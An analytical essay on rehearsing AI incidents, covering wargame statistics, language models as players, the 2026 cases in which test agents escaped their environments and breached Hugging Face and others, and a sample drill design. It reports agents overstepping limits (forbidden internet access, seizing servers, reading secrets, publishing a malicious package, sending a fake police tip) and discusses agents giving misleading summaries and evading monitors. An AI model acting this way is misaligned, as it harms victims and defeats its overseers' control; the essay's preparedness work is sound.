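If a failure appeared in 20 per cent of plays, four games, as in Robot Insurgency, would have a 59 per cent chance of revealing it at least once. Ten games would have an 89 per cent chance, and 11 would be needed to pass 90 per cent. If the failure appeared in only 5 per cent of plays, organisers would need 45 games to pass 90 per cent, and seven games would have less than a one-in-three chance of revealing it. A single annual exercise that goes smoothly is therefore poor evidence that such a failure won't happen.

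Real plays are not independent. RAND's groups face the same basic scenario, and some players join because others recommended them. Smith and colleagues also made small changes between runs based on earlier discussions. This can improve the game, but later groups then play a slightly different game, shaped by the groups before them.

Repeating one scenario can be much less likely to reveal a failure than playing several different ones. Suppose that only half of the scenarios an author might plausibly write allow the two agencies to misunderstand each other, and that the failure appears in 40 per cent of plays of those scenarios. The average across all scenarios is then 20 per cent. Seven plays of one scenario have only about a 49 per cent chance of revealing the failure, and no number of repeats can raise that above 50 per cent, because half the time the author has written a scenario in which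 it can't happen. Playing seven different scenarios once each raises the chance to 79 per cent if their authors work independently.

The calculation also assumes that notetakers recognise the failure every time it occurs. If they recognise it only half the time, the chance of recording it at least once in seven independent games falls from 79 to 52 per cent.

### Language models as players

Language models would make exercises easier to repeat, but they may not behave enough like the people they replace. In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University had an off-the-shelf version of ChatGPT play Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and other senior military representatives. The simulated crisis began when a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard (Wolfe, 2026, *Playing the Adversary*).

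The model handled the mechanics of playing Russia well. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and staged media footage that made the boarding look like aggression. These moves split the attachés between those who wanted to keep pressing and those who feared losing the argument in public, which is the effect a human team playing Russia would aim for.

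However, Russia specialists thought the model was too measured. It never made a direct nuclear threat, sent no personal messages between leaders and raised the pressure in steady steps, sometimes with little regard for what NATO had done. It also proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment that served no obvious purpose. Wolfe attributes some of this to the instructions, which penalised escalation and described Russia as a set of institutions without saying much about how Vladimir Putin takes risks. The report covers one game with one model and no human Russian team for comparison, so it is better evidence that a model can keep a game going than that it can predict what Russia would do.

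Other researchers have found models too aggressive. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes a comparison by Lamparth and colleagues in which models playing a US-China crisis were significantly more aggressive than national security experts and very sensitive to the scenario's wording. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) recounts earlier simulations in which eight model-controlled nations chose from 27 actions over 14 simulated days. None of the models tested reduced tensions over the course of a game. The paper shows that users can greatly reduce the escalation with simple interventions. This helps anyone who wants a calmer model, but it also makes models less reliable as a guide to how people would behave, because the organiser can get either war or restraint by adjusting the set-up.

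Results also depend on which model plays. In a tournament of repeated cooperation games by Payne and Alloui-Cros, which *AI Arms and Influence* also describes, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when it badly hurt their results. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) notes earlier findings that how closely models resemble people varies with the model and the scenario. A thousand games played with one company's model could therefore mostly reflect how that company trained it.

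In simpler games, models can reproduce people's average behaviour fairly well. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reviews studies in which models matched the spread of human choices in games of trust, fairness and cooperation, though some were kinder than real people. It also finds that more capable models make the same choice more often. This is a serious problem for anyone repeating a game to find rare failures, because if a model nearly always makes the same decision, 1,000 runs may contain little more information than ten. Newer models could make the problem worse.

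People also still outperform models in some contests, such as Colonel Blotto, a game in which each player divides limited forces among several battlefields without seeing the opponent's choice. *Not Yet* (2026) found that humans did better even when the tournament included equal numbers of human and model strategies. The best human players concentrated on five of the nine battlefields but left some forces on the other four. The models' strategies were plausible but less well adapted to what opponents did, and the paper concludes that models "are not reliable substitutes for human subjects".

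Teams that mix people and models may be more practical. In *AgentBnB* (Anwar and Liu, 2025), a browser version of a card game about cyberattacks, one person plays with teammates controlled by models. Four graduate students tried it and said they were more likely to use it than the physical cards. Their high scores on a simple knowledge quiz left little room to measure learning, and four students would be too few anyway. In earlier work with the same card game, teams made up only of models uncovered the whole attack in at most 36 per cent of games. Dice decide whether an action succeeds, so even a team that chose well could lose, and it is hard to judge the models from that figure without a human score for comparison.

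For now, organisers could use AI models to test a scenario before people play it. A few hundred cheap runs with several companies' models and varied instructions might expose a contradiction in the story or a move the facilitator has no answer to. The runs might also produce a coordination failure the author hadn't thought of. Organisers could then put human players in the same position to see whether they make the same mistake.

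## How responders fared in the AI agent incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI companies faced some of the problems that players in scenario games had only discussed. Their agents left test environments and entered other organisations' systems, and people on both sides had to work out what was happening and whom to tell. These events were much smaller than the crises in the games, but the delays were real, so the incidents are better evidence of what to rehearse than players' comments during a game. However, most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

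### The Hugging Face breach from both sides

The best-documented case is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives many times to the minute. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) records what the company knew on 16 July, before anyone had identified the attacker. The table combines the two accounts, with times in UTC.

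| Date | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that it need not stop | |
| 5–7 July | After an outage and a second alert, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal server. They take it offline, save its storage and rebuild it, and cyber tests resume on 7 July | |
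| 11–13 July | The tests continue | Agents break into production systems, mostly over a weekend |
| 13–16 July | | Staff detect the intrusion, remove it, call in forensic specialists and tell law enforcement. On 16 July they publish an account |
| 17 July | Staff contact Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data is affected | |
| 19 July | A third alert arrives at 12:03; responders begin stopping ExploitGym at 17:37 | |
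| 20 July | Responders find Hugging Face passwords and keys among saved files and ask for them to be replaced | Staff have already replaced two of them, and learn where the attack came from |
| 21 July | The company discloses its role publicly | |
| 23–29 July | Staff shut down the related models, the last copy on 29 July | |

OpenAI's staff were the first to notice agents misbehaving, but Hugging Face's staff discovered the break-in. Hugging Face removed the intruder from its own systems without knowing where it came from. The company learned the source on 20 July, four days after disclosing the break-in publicly and nine days after the first compromise.

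The most instructive decision came on 27 June, when on-call staff let the run continue. Monitoring had already raised an alert, and responders had correctly traced it to agents using a server both as a message board and as a route through the network. OpenAI does not say why the staff did so. One plausible explanation is that a cybersecurity test is supposed to produce activity that looks like an attack, so an alert during one is easy to dismiss.

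OpenAI says that on 5 July the leaders in charge of detection and response did not know about the message board or its significance, although responders had identified it eight days earlier. They repaired the server and restarted the tests, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

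On 17 July OpenAI and Hugging Face discussed the break-in without realising that OpenAI had caused it. They found the connection three days later, when OpenAI made a routine request for Hugging Face to replace the exposed credentials. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this discovery his favourite detail. Hugging Face had also seen the name of an OpenAI server and an outside storage account that the agents had used. This suggests that comparing evidence on 17 July might have revealed the connection three days earlier, though OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face first found the server name.

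Hugging Face's investigators had another problem when they tried to use AI models to sort through more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial models they tried first blocked the requests, because a log full of attack commands looks much like an attack. Few exercise writers would have thought of this. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The company estimates that they then did in hours what usually takes days. Hugging Face hosts open models and so has an interest in promoting them, but its advice to have a suitable model ready before an incident is sensible. A company could check in an afternoon whether its own model will accept such a log.

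### Who checked the accounts

OpenAI brought in outside lawyers and the security company CrowdStrike, and worked with JFrog, which makes the server software that the agents had compromised. In an update on 29 July, OpenAI (2026) said it was also working with METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study the risks of advanced AI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the resulting investigation, which was based on a total of six days at OpenAI's premises. In a separate summary, Greenblatt (2026) put the number of agents on the message board at about 1,200, so stopping a single run would not have been enough.

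Their investigation examined the agents rather than the people responding to them. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, while Wijk and colleagues, in the version on Redwood's website, give the starting date as 26 June. Both periods end before the alert of 19 July, so the investigation cannot confirm what OpenAI says about its response from then on. CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's findings, but as an adviser to OpenAI's lawyers.

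METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, these would examine which safeguards were active and whether the developer's planned corrections would address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. ExecutiveGov reported that Senator Edward Markey had introduced a bill in September to create a five-member federal board to investigate major cyber and AI incidents. The board would have no regulatory powers, but if Congress gave it the power to demand records, it would not depend on the company to choose the dates, as an invited investigator would.

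### Victims who waited longer

OpenAI told the Australian government about a breach involving the Medicare portal 84 days after it happened, according to the TechRadar commentary by Mitiga's co-founder. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. The figure does not show whether OpenAI spent most of that time unaware of the breach or deciding what to say about it. OpenAI needed better monitoring if it was unaware, or a rule about who may call a foreign government if it was undecided. An exercise could test such a rule fairly cheaply.

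On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One model had also published a malicious software package. TechRadar's commentary lists a security vendor and 14 other systems that installed it. A list of emergency contacts at partner companies would not have helped much with the package, because its victims were whoever happened to download it.

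In another Anthropic incident, which involved no break-in, one of the company's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and this went undetected for 72 days. The police are used to false tips from people and may have had no reason to suspect that this one came from an AI company's test.

Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. It may have been investigating during that time, or it may have known much earlier without saying so publicly.

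| Incident | Interval | Length | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | First compromise to detection by the victim | 2–5 days | OpenAI; Hugging Face | Inferred: Hugging Face says only "earlier this week" |
| Hugging Face | First compromise to OpenAI finding the link | 9 days | OpenAI | Documented dates |
| Hugging Face | Victim's public notice to learning the source | 4 days | OpenAI; Hugging Face | Documented dates |
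| Hugging Face | Alert of 27 June to stopping ExploitGym on 19 July | 22 days, with a break in cyber tests before 7 July | OpenAI | Documented dates |
| Hugging Face | Alert of 19 July to the start of the shutdown | 5 hours 34 minutes | OpenAI | Documented times |
| Hugging Face | Start of the shutdown to the last related model copy | 10 days | OpenAI | Documented dates |
| Medicare portal | Breach to notice to the Australian government | 84 days | TechRadar | Reported in a commentary |
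| Anthropic, three organisations | Earliest tests to public disclosure | At least 3 months | Anadolu Agency | Inferred from "April" and 30 July |
| Anthropic, false police tip | Tip sent to detection | 72 days | TechRadar | Reported in a commentary |
| Google, three companies | Breach to confirmation | About 4 months | TechRadar | Reported in a commentary |

These intervals start and end at different events, so they can't be used to rank the companies. But they suggest that a victim's own announcement matters. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and published an account within days, so OpenAI's responders already knew about a break-in when they found the stolen credentials. Without such an announcement, a developer may learn of a breach only by searching its old records.

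### Where the response was slow

Hugging Face quickly recognised that an AI agent was attacking it, because thousands of actions were coming from a swarm of short-lived machines. It had more difficulty identifying the operator. On 16 July it thought the attacker might be using a hosted model with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted open-weight model. It did not mention the possibility that an AI company was running a test. Responders who have read about the incident will probably consider that possibility sooner, but many will not have read about it.

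There is little evidence that anyone struggled to find Hugging Face's contact details. The company publishes a security address, and OpenAI was already a customer. Finding the owners of 15 unrelated systems that had installed a malicious package was presumably harder.

Responders were slow to decide to stop. Even on 19 July, they took more than five hours to start shutting down the test. Meanwhile, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from an internal OpenAI store, including credentials for the company's own monitoring tool. Under a stricter rule OpenAI has since adopted for the most serious alerts, on-call staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. They no longer need proof of danger to stop a run, which is probably right for highly capable agents, although false alarms will now interrupt more research.

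OpenAI also says its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but the 27 June alert came two weeks before the breach and did not prevent it. An earlier warning helps only if the person who receives it is willing to act and has the authority. OpenAI now plans to specify who may pause work, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart, which suggests that at least some of this was unclear in July.

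All three alerts that OpenAI's responders investigated came on a weekend: Saturday 27 June, Sunday 5 July (the day after Independence Day) and Sunday 19 July. Hugging Face's intruders also did most of their damage over a weekend, and the company later changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes "any day of the week". Neither company blames weekend staffing, so any effect it had is a guess. A functional exercise would have to run on a weekend to test that guess.

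OpenAI did better at preserving evidence. Its responders saved the compromised server's storage before rebuilding the server, and later saved the files from the outside storage account that revealed the link to Hugging Face. Victims who learn of a breach late are more likely to lose evidence. Organisations typically keep logs for 90 days, according to TechRadar's commentary, so an agency that learned of a breach after 84 days might have less than a week to save its records, and one that learned after four months might find them gone.

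Reporting to foreign governments seems to have been the least developed part of the response, although the Australian case is thin evidence. Under the rules discussed so far, reports mostly go to a developer's own regulators. California's deadlines, for example, apply to reports to a state emergency office, and someone would still have to decide to notify the Australian government.

### The federal practices of October

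On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices that address many of these weaknesses. National Law Review groups them by stage. Two cover preparation, which includes limiting what an agent can reach and building ways to stop it quickly. Two cover detection, which includes testing the monitors themselves. In the response stage, developers should save evidence, shut down affected agents and pause similar ones. One practice covers recovery, and the last three cover reporting to affected parties, the government and the public.

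The practices recommend drills to help prepare staff, severity scores for incidents, and a channel for outsiders to report problems. National Law Review's summary doesn't specify the form or frequency of the drills. The agencies also want developers to use both people and AI systems to attack their own controls before using them, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A drill could have revealed that on-call staff might trace an alert correctly and then let the run continue, which these tests of the technology would not have shown.

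Before restarting agents after an incident, a developer should check that its strengthened controls would have caught what happened, for example by replaying the agents' recorded actions. This is similar to the repeat test in a good improvement plan, but the next agent may do something else. After the repairs of 5 and 6 July, the agents used a different, previously unknown flaw, so passing a replay of the June actions could have given everyone false confidence. A more useful replay would also send the original alerts to staff who had not seen them before and record whether they stopped the run.

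For incidents during a model's training, the recovery practice also includes the unusual precaution of avoiding corrections that reinforce the bad behaviour or make it harder to detect later. For instance, if a developer penalised a model only when a monitor caught it, the model might learn to avoid the monitor.

Developers should then write an after-action report. OpenAI's technical report comes close, with a detailed chronology, causes and a list of corrections. By FEMA's standards it is weaker as an improvement plan, because the corrections have no named owners and almost no completion dates, and many are things the company "is developing" or "will" do.

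Lawyers' involvement may make later reports less open. A law firm's commentary in National Law Review advises companies to consider having lawyers direct investigations and after-action reports, so that the companies can keep them confidential in court. This is reasonable advice to a client, but it conflicts with the agencies' request that developers share timelines and transcripts with investigators on the victim's side. Companies should decide before an incident which facts their lawyers will release on the first day.

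The agencies also ask developers to report near-misses voluntarily to NIST and the NSA, once they have met any legal duty to report. The reports should explain both what the agent did without permission and which system it compromised. OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw in JFrog's software on 6 July, one day after finding the compromised server. Security teams have reported software flaws to manufacturers for decades, but there seems to have been no equally familiar way to warn other AI developers that agents were leaving one another messages.

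Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates continuous information sharing among developers, researchers and governments from formal notices to a designated authority. Near-misses probably belong in the first category, because companies will report more of them if a report isn't an admission of fault. But several of OpenAI's early events were too serious to count as near-misses, because agents that take over a server have already compromised the operator's controls.

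### The objection that victims are neglected

The TechRadar commentary criticises the agencies' definition and also objects that the practices tell developers how to monitor their agents but offer victims little help. The recommended monitoring covers the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network, but not the accounts, access tokens and permissions through which an agent acts in somebody else's system. A developer can revoke only the credentials it controls, so the victim has to find and cancel the rest.

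The author's company sells security services, and the charge of neglect is somewhat overstated. Under the practices, developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including organisations that were not its final target. A document with a narrow audience can also be more specific.

Still, Hugging Face's experience supports much of the criticism. It had to detect the intrusion, analyse it and replace its credentials before the developer knew anything had happened there. The commentary suggests that potential victims keep logs for longer and make sure AI companies can find their security contacts. It also advises them to treat an agent's intrusion like any other and report it to the authorities. These steps would also help against ordinary criminals, so a company has reason to take them even if it doubts that rogue agents are a serious threat.

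### What NIST plans next

NIST had begun working on AI incidents before the summer. Its workshop on 14 May drew more than 400 participants, and the agenda lists Ian Reynolds of Hugging Face on a panel about responsibilities for incidents involving AI agents. According to OpenAI's later reconstruction, one of the company's agents had posted the first request on the message board two days before the workshop.

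NIST Internal Report 8621, which summarises the workshop and sets out plans, was published only after the summer's incidents. Participants had recommended tabletop exercises about agent failures, according to ExecutiveGov. They had also asked for contracts that require suppliers to notify customers of incidents and provide evidence, because a cloud provider or model developer may hold records the responder needs. Such contracts would help a company whose own AI supplier causes an incident, but not a victim like the Philadelphia police if it had no contract with the developer.

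NIST plans to set up a community of interest where government, companies and researchers can share lessons. MeriTalk reported that tabletop exercises could help this group decide which gaps in the guidance to fill first. NIST also intends to revise SP 800-61, its guidance on incident response. It is considering a Part A for cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and a possible Part B for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

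This division makes sense for someone who already knows the cause. But the break-in at Hugging Face could fall under Part A for Hugging Face and Part B for OpenAI, and for several days neither company knew that they were dealing with the same incident. NIST could give the draft parts to two teams in a tabletop exercise, tell each team only what its company knew on 17 July, and see whether the guidance leads them to compare evidence.

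Other planned work concerns which records organisations should keep. Investigators want records of an agent's prompts, outputs and tool use, but these may contain customers' private information. A tabletop exercise could also explore this conflict if the players include a privacy lawyer.

The road map sets no deadlines, but NIST can start holding exercises before it finishes the guidance. It could borrow from a 60-minute role-play session about a failing AI system, which In-Q-Tel (2026) presented at the May workshop.

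## Designing a multi-party drill for an AI incident without precedent

Exercise planners normally start from an event they understand. A planner who writes an inject about a stolen password knows how the thief got in, what the logs would show and what a competent team would do next. Nobody knows these things about a new kind of incident. If planners invent the details, they may only prepare people for their own guess, but if they leave the details out, the players have nothing to investigate.

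Planners can avoid much of this difficulty by testing what responders have to do in any serious incident. Emergency managers call this an all-hazards approach. American emergency plans commonly have annexes for functions such as public warning and evacuation, and others for particular hazards such as floods. A county that can warn its residents about a flood can use the same staff and equipment to warn them about a chemical spill, though the advice will be different. Players in the game Smith and colleagues describe wanted "no-regret" responses, which follow similar reasoning.

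### Six functions and a hidden cause

An AI incident calls for at least six functions.

| Function | What responders must do in any incident | What depends on the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise | Notice that something is wrong and tell a person who can act | The signs: a burglar may leave a broken lock, but an agent with valid permission may not |
| Decide | Choose a course before the facts are complete, and record why | How much damage a mistaken shutdown would do |
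| Notify | Give people at risk facts they can use | Who is at risk: one victim, every customer or other AI developers |
| Contain | Stop the harm from spreading, and check that it has stopped | Which account, model or software to cut off |
| Restore | Bring services back safely | What somebody must fix and test first |
| Explain | Keep the evidence, and separate what is known from what is guessed | Which records matter |

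To test these functions, planners write several possible causes that would each produce the same opening evidence, then pick one at random. This keeps players from guessing the cause from the organiser's interests, as they might if a cybersecurity agency always wrote scenarios about foreign hackers.

The expected responses in the events list also change. In an ordinary exercise, a team might be expected to call its cloud provider. Here, it would be expected to decide within 30 minutes whether to pause a system, and to write down its reasons. Evaluators would criticise the choice itself only if it was unreasonable given the evidence the team had at the time.

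If a team responds well when an incident has one cause and badly when it has another, its plan probably relies on a hidden assumption. For example, a company might warn victims promptly when a thief has misused its AI, but wait three days for its lawyers when its own agent is at fault.

The list of functions is still a guess about what will matter. Exercise Cygnus left out containment, and few planners would have listed Hugging Face's need for an AI model that would read its attack logs. Organisers should therefore leave some time unscripted so that unlisted needs can come up, and ask every party at the end what it needed but did not have.

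### What AI changes

Human players cannot act as fast as an AI agent, so a drill can test what they decided beforehand instead of how quickly they react. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, recommends "circuit breakers", automatic controls that stop a process when it passes a set limit, as stock exchanges halt trading during a crash. They should fail safe, so that a broken circuit breaker disconnects the system instead of leaving it running. The drill can show whether such a limit exists, who may override it, and whether an engineer alerted on a Saturday knows what has stopped.

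Many copies of an agent can also act at once. Responders usually isolate a machine or lock an account, which may stop only some of the copies if the copies hold different passwords. A team could then report success while most of the activity continues, and evaluators should record how long the team takes to realize its mistake.

Another difficulty is that some of the evidence may come from the system under suspicion. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, imagine an AI assistant that suggests improvements to the computer environment confining it. The company's scientists do not always understand why the suggestions would work. The assistant appears helpful, but its testers don't believe they could tell if it were lying. Investigators face a milder version of this problem whenever they ask an agent to summarise what it did. A drill can easily reproduce that version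 by giving players the agent's tidy summary and releasing contradictory network records only to those who ask for them.

Responders may depend on the AI they are investigating. If Northfield Foods, the invented grocery distributor, uses a security assistant built on the suspect model, it loses the assistant when the developer pauses the model. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) sensibly recommends returning to an earlier model and standardising fallback modes. But an older model may have the same fault, and Northfield's staff may never have used the fallback.

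Finally, a developer may have to shut down its own product. In the Coalition for Secure AI's sample division of responsibilities, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, and the legal and compliance team for external communications. This is reasonable inside one company, but it means that a warning to victims outside the company depends on lawyers whose client might be liable. Governments may not be able to make up for this. In RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, officials had no trustworthy way to assess a model's risks themselves and had to rely on the developer's voluntary, possibly biased assessment.

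Most of these changes make the six functions harder to perform, but they are still the right functions to test. Containment is the exception, because the right action can depend heavily on the cause. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidental loss of control, such as automated systems reacting to one another too quickly, from adversarial loss of control, in which an AI works against the people trying to stop it. Responders to an accident can break the connection, investigate and restart, but against an adversary they should keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

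Responders who mistake an adversary for an accident will restart too soon, while those who mistake an accident for an adversary may keep hospitals and shops offline for no reason. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that it is very important to tell the two apart during detection, but leaves the question for later work. A drill should therefore make players choose a containment measure before they can know which kind of incident they face, then test how readily they change it.

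### What the preparedness proposals want from exercises

Several groups have proposed ways to prepare for AI emergencies, but some of these proposals are much more useful than others for designing a drill.

The early statement by Wasil and colleagues recommends regular drills to check that the government's response would work in a real crisis, and revising the plans afterwards. It also recommends a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise AI emergencies, and plans with "triggers" for when to activate them. Drills are one of ten recommendations, and the two sentences about them in the summary don't specify who should take part or what type of drill to run. But an exercise could test both the hotline and the triggers.

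In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) recommend that AI developers write clear escalation protocols and train on them regularly. They also found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Staff can't practise escalating at a threshold nobody has set, but a drill could help the people writing one. If organisers gave six teams the same evidence and each team escalated at a different point, those people would at least know how much the teams' judgements differed.

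In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report from the Center for a New American Security, Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025) focus mainly on who should take part. They want regular tabletop exercises for government, companies and non-profits. They propose that CISA lead exercises specifically about AI, with technical help from leading AI companies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's unit for testing AI models. Their proposed definition of an AI incident covers attacks on AI, attacks that use AI, and failures or misuse of AI with wider effects, so it would let CISA rehearse more than cyberattacks. They also suggest testing AI companies' readiness in adversarial exercises, much as regulators stress-test banks, which would reveal more than a tabletop exercise.

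The Institute for Security and Technology mainly contributes a common vocabulary. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) list seven warning signs, including deception and the unauthorised acquisition of resources, and warning levels from 0 to 5. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in products already in use. Level 4 includes measurable harm and cases in which three or more signs appear together. Two tabletop exercises convinced them that there was a gap in knowledge about what loss of control could involve.

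The levels are less useful to an on-call engineer, because they mostly describe how widespread the danger has become, and the engineer needs to know whether to stop a particular run. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also concede that the danger may arise in a way nobody foresaw, and that at critical levels there may be too little time to contain it after it is detected. A drill could at least check whether a developer, a victim and a government agency assign the same level to the same evidence.

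Gruetzemacher's classification of response measures is helpful for designing drills, though Gruetzemacher does not call for them. Class 0 measures affect at most a single facility, Class 1 measures restrict infrastructure such as networks and data centres, and Class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure, including electricity, on a wide scale. Organisers could rehearse Class 0 measures realistically and parts of Class 1 by simulation, but would have to leave Class 2 to scenario games. No response plan will help if regaining control is impossible, and Gruetzemacher recommends making infrastructure harder for an AI to take over.

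| Proposal | Exercises it recommends | Most useful to a designer | Main gap for a designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues, 2024 | Regular emergency drills | Triggers and a hotline to test | Players and format |
| Somani and colleagues, 2025 | Regular training by developers | Focus on escalation | No agreed threshold to train to |
| Egan and colleagues, 2025 | Regular tabletops with public, private and non-profit players | Convener, participants and types of incident | Tabletops don't test real actions |
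| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 2026 | None specified, though they ran two | Shared warning signs and levels | Little guidance for a decision within minutes |
| Gruetzemacher, 2026 | None | Matching containment to the kind of incident | Detection and verification |

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends that AI companies, computing providers and government agencies run regular tabletop exercises so that staff remember the procedures and earlier close calls. Computing providers need to take part because they can cut off the hardware that runaway agents would need. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes what an AI system has permission to do from what its surroundings make possible. This distinction is useful for writing injects, since an agent may have no permission to use the internet but still have a working connection.

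*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for AI-focused exercises and separate playbooks for AI providers, organisations that use AI, and regulators. It describes current response practice as fragmented and sometimes improvised. Separate playbooks make sense, but a drill for only one of these groups couldn't test whether the playbooks work together.

### An illustrative drill

The design below is an illustration. Nobody has run it, and its numbers are choices a planner might make, not research findings.

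Eight parties take part: an AI developer, the cloud provider that rents servers to it, two victims, a national cyber agency, a national AI institute, a foreign government and the regulator that receives reports of AI incidents. One victim is Northfield Foods, whose security software uses the developer's model. The other, a hospital group in the foreign country, has no contract with the developer and has probably never heard of it. Each party sends about five people who would do the same jobs in a real incident, including a lawyer and someone with authority to shut systems down.

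The organisers set five objectives:

- Within 30 minutes of a serious alert, the developer pauses the activity or establishes that the alert is false.
- Within 60 minutes of any party being able to identify a victim, a named person tells that victim what has happened and what to do.
- By hour 24, at least six of the eight parties have a correct picture of the incident.
- The developer does not restart a paused system until someone outside the company has seen a test of the correction.
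- At hour 72, the parties' accounts agree on the main facts and say what remains unknown.

The scenario lasts 72 hours, but the players have one eight-hour day. If the clock ran nine times faster, a ten-minute phone call would take up an hour and a half of the scenario, making every measurement of time useless. The organisers therefore play four periods at normal speed and skip the hours between them. Before each skip, every party writes down what it would do in the missing hours, and controllers work out the results.

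| Real time | Scenario hours | Scenario day |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00–11:00 | 0–3 | Saturday, from 10:00 |
| 11:15–13:15 | 22–24 | Sunday, from 08:00 |
| 14:00–16:00 | 46–48 | Monday, from 08:00 |
| 16:15–17:15 | 71–72 | Tuesday, from 09:00 |

The scenario begins on a weekend because the alerts at OpenAI began on one. An organiser who wanted to test real weekend staffing would also have to hold the drill on a Saturday.

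### Three causes and eleven injects

In every version of the drill, hundreds of AI agents are working on a research task on the developer's rented servers, and some are entering other organisations' systems. The organisers draw lots to decide why those agents are doing so.

In this scenario, someone has left a network connection open, and the agents use it, without being told to, to get what they need for their task. The developer has to stop the run, close the connection and check similar runs.

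In one scenario, a criminal has used a researcher's stolen login to start the run and is directing the agents. Stopping the run helps only until the criminal starts another, so the developer has to find every login the criminal has.

In the poisoned-manual scenario, the run is genuine, but the agents are following hidden instructions from a software manual they read. The developer has to warn everyone whose agents may have read it, including competitors.

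In the first version, AI causes the harm. In the second, an attacker uses AI as a tool, and in the third, AI is the target. Only the first, in which an agent acts without instructions, would count as a control incident under the federal practices of October 2026. Players who settle on a definition in the first hour may therefore follow the wrong procedure for the rest of the day.

| Hour | Recipient | Inject | Function and standard |
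|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Northfield's duty analyst | Someone using a valid account has cancelled 40 supplier orders | Recognise: tell a person who can lock the account within 15 minutes |
| 0:20 | Hospital group | A program with a valid key is copying appointment records | Recognise: tell the national authorities within an hour |
| 0:40 | Developer's on-call engineer | An alert shows 400 agents sending far more traffic than their task needs | Decide: pause the run or establish a false alarm by 1:10 |
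| 1:15 | Cloud provider | A security researcher's complaint names the hospital and an address on the developer's rented servers | Notify: reach both the developer and the hospital by 2:15 |
| 1:45 | Developer | An agent's summary states that every copy kept to its task; the network records contradict it, but players must ask for them | Explain: obtain and save records the agents could not alter |
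| 2:15, only if the developer has paused its model for customers | Northfield and the cyber agency | Their AI security assistants stop working | Contain: continue by other means within 30 minutes |
| 22:00 | Foreign government | A newspaper calls the hospital intrusion an attack by the developer's home country | Notify: reach the right foreign official before accusing anyone |
| 23:00 | Developer | New evidence points to the cause drawn by lot | Decide: change the containment measures and tell everyone affected |
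| 46:00 | Cloud provider | The same activity appears from another customer's account | Contain: withdraw any claim that the incident is over |
| 47:00 | Developer and AI institute | Large customers want the model back by noon; the institute has finished half its tests | Restore: agree on written conditions for a restart |
| 71:00 | Regulator | A minister wants a one-page public account from each party | Explain: separate facts, inferences and unknowns |

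The inject at hour 46 works in all three versions of the drill. Depending on the version, players learn that the uninstructed agents have saved their task under an account whose password they found, that the thief has a second login, or that another customer's agents have read the manual. Players who thought they had finished must start again. Gruetzemacher warns that responders who relax containment before removing the threat return to roughly where they began, and the inject shows whether anyone checked that the threat was gone.

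Players need to see a consequence of delay, so controllers add five compromised accounts for every ten minutes that the original run continues. If the developer stops it 30 minutes after the alert, the agents reach 15 more accounts, compared with 165 if it takes about five and a half hours, as OpenAI did on 19 July. Real agents might spread much faster or not at all.

One drill tests only one cause. Comparing all three would require three runs, with different staff each time, and would cost nearly three times as much. A cheaper compromise is to run the full drill for one cause and discuss the others in a tabletop exercise the next morning. The discussion would expose some assumptions in the parties' plans, but it wouldn't show whether people would do what they say.

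### Keeping the drill off real systems

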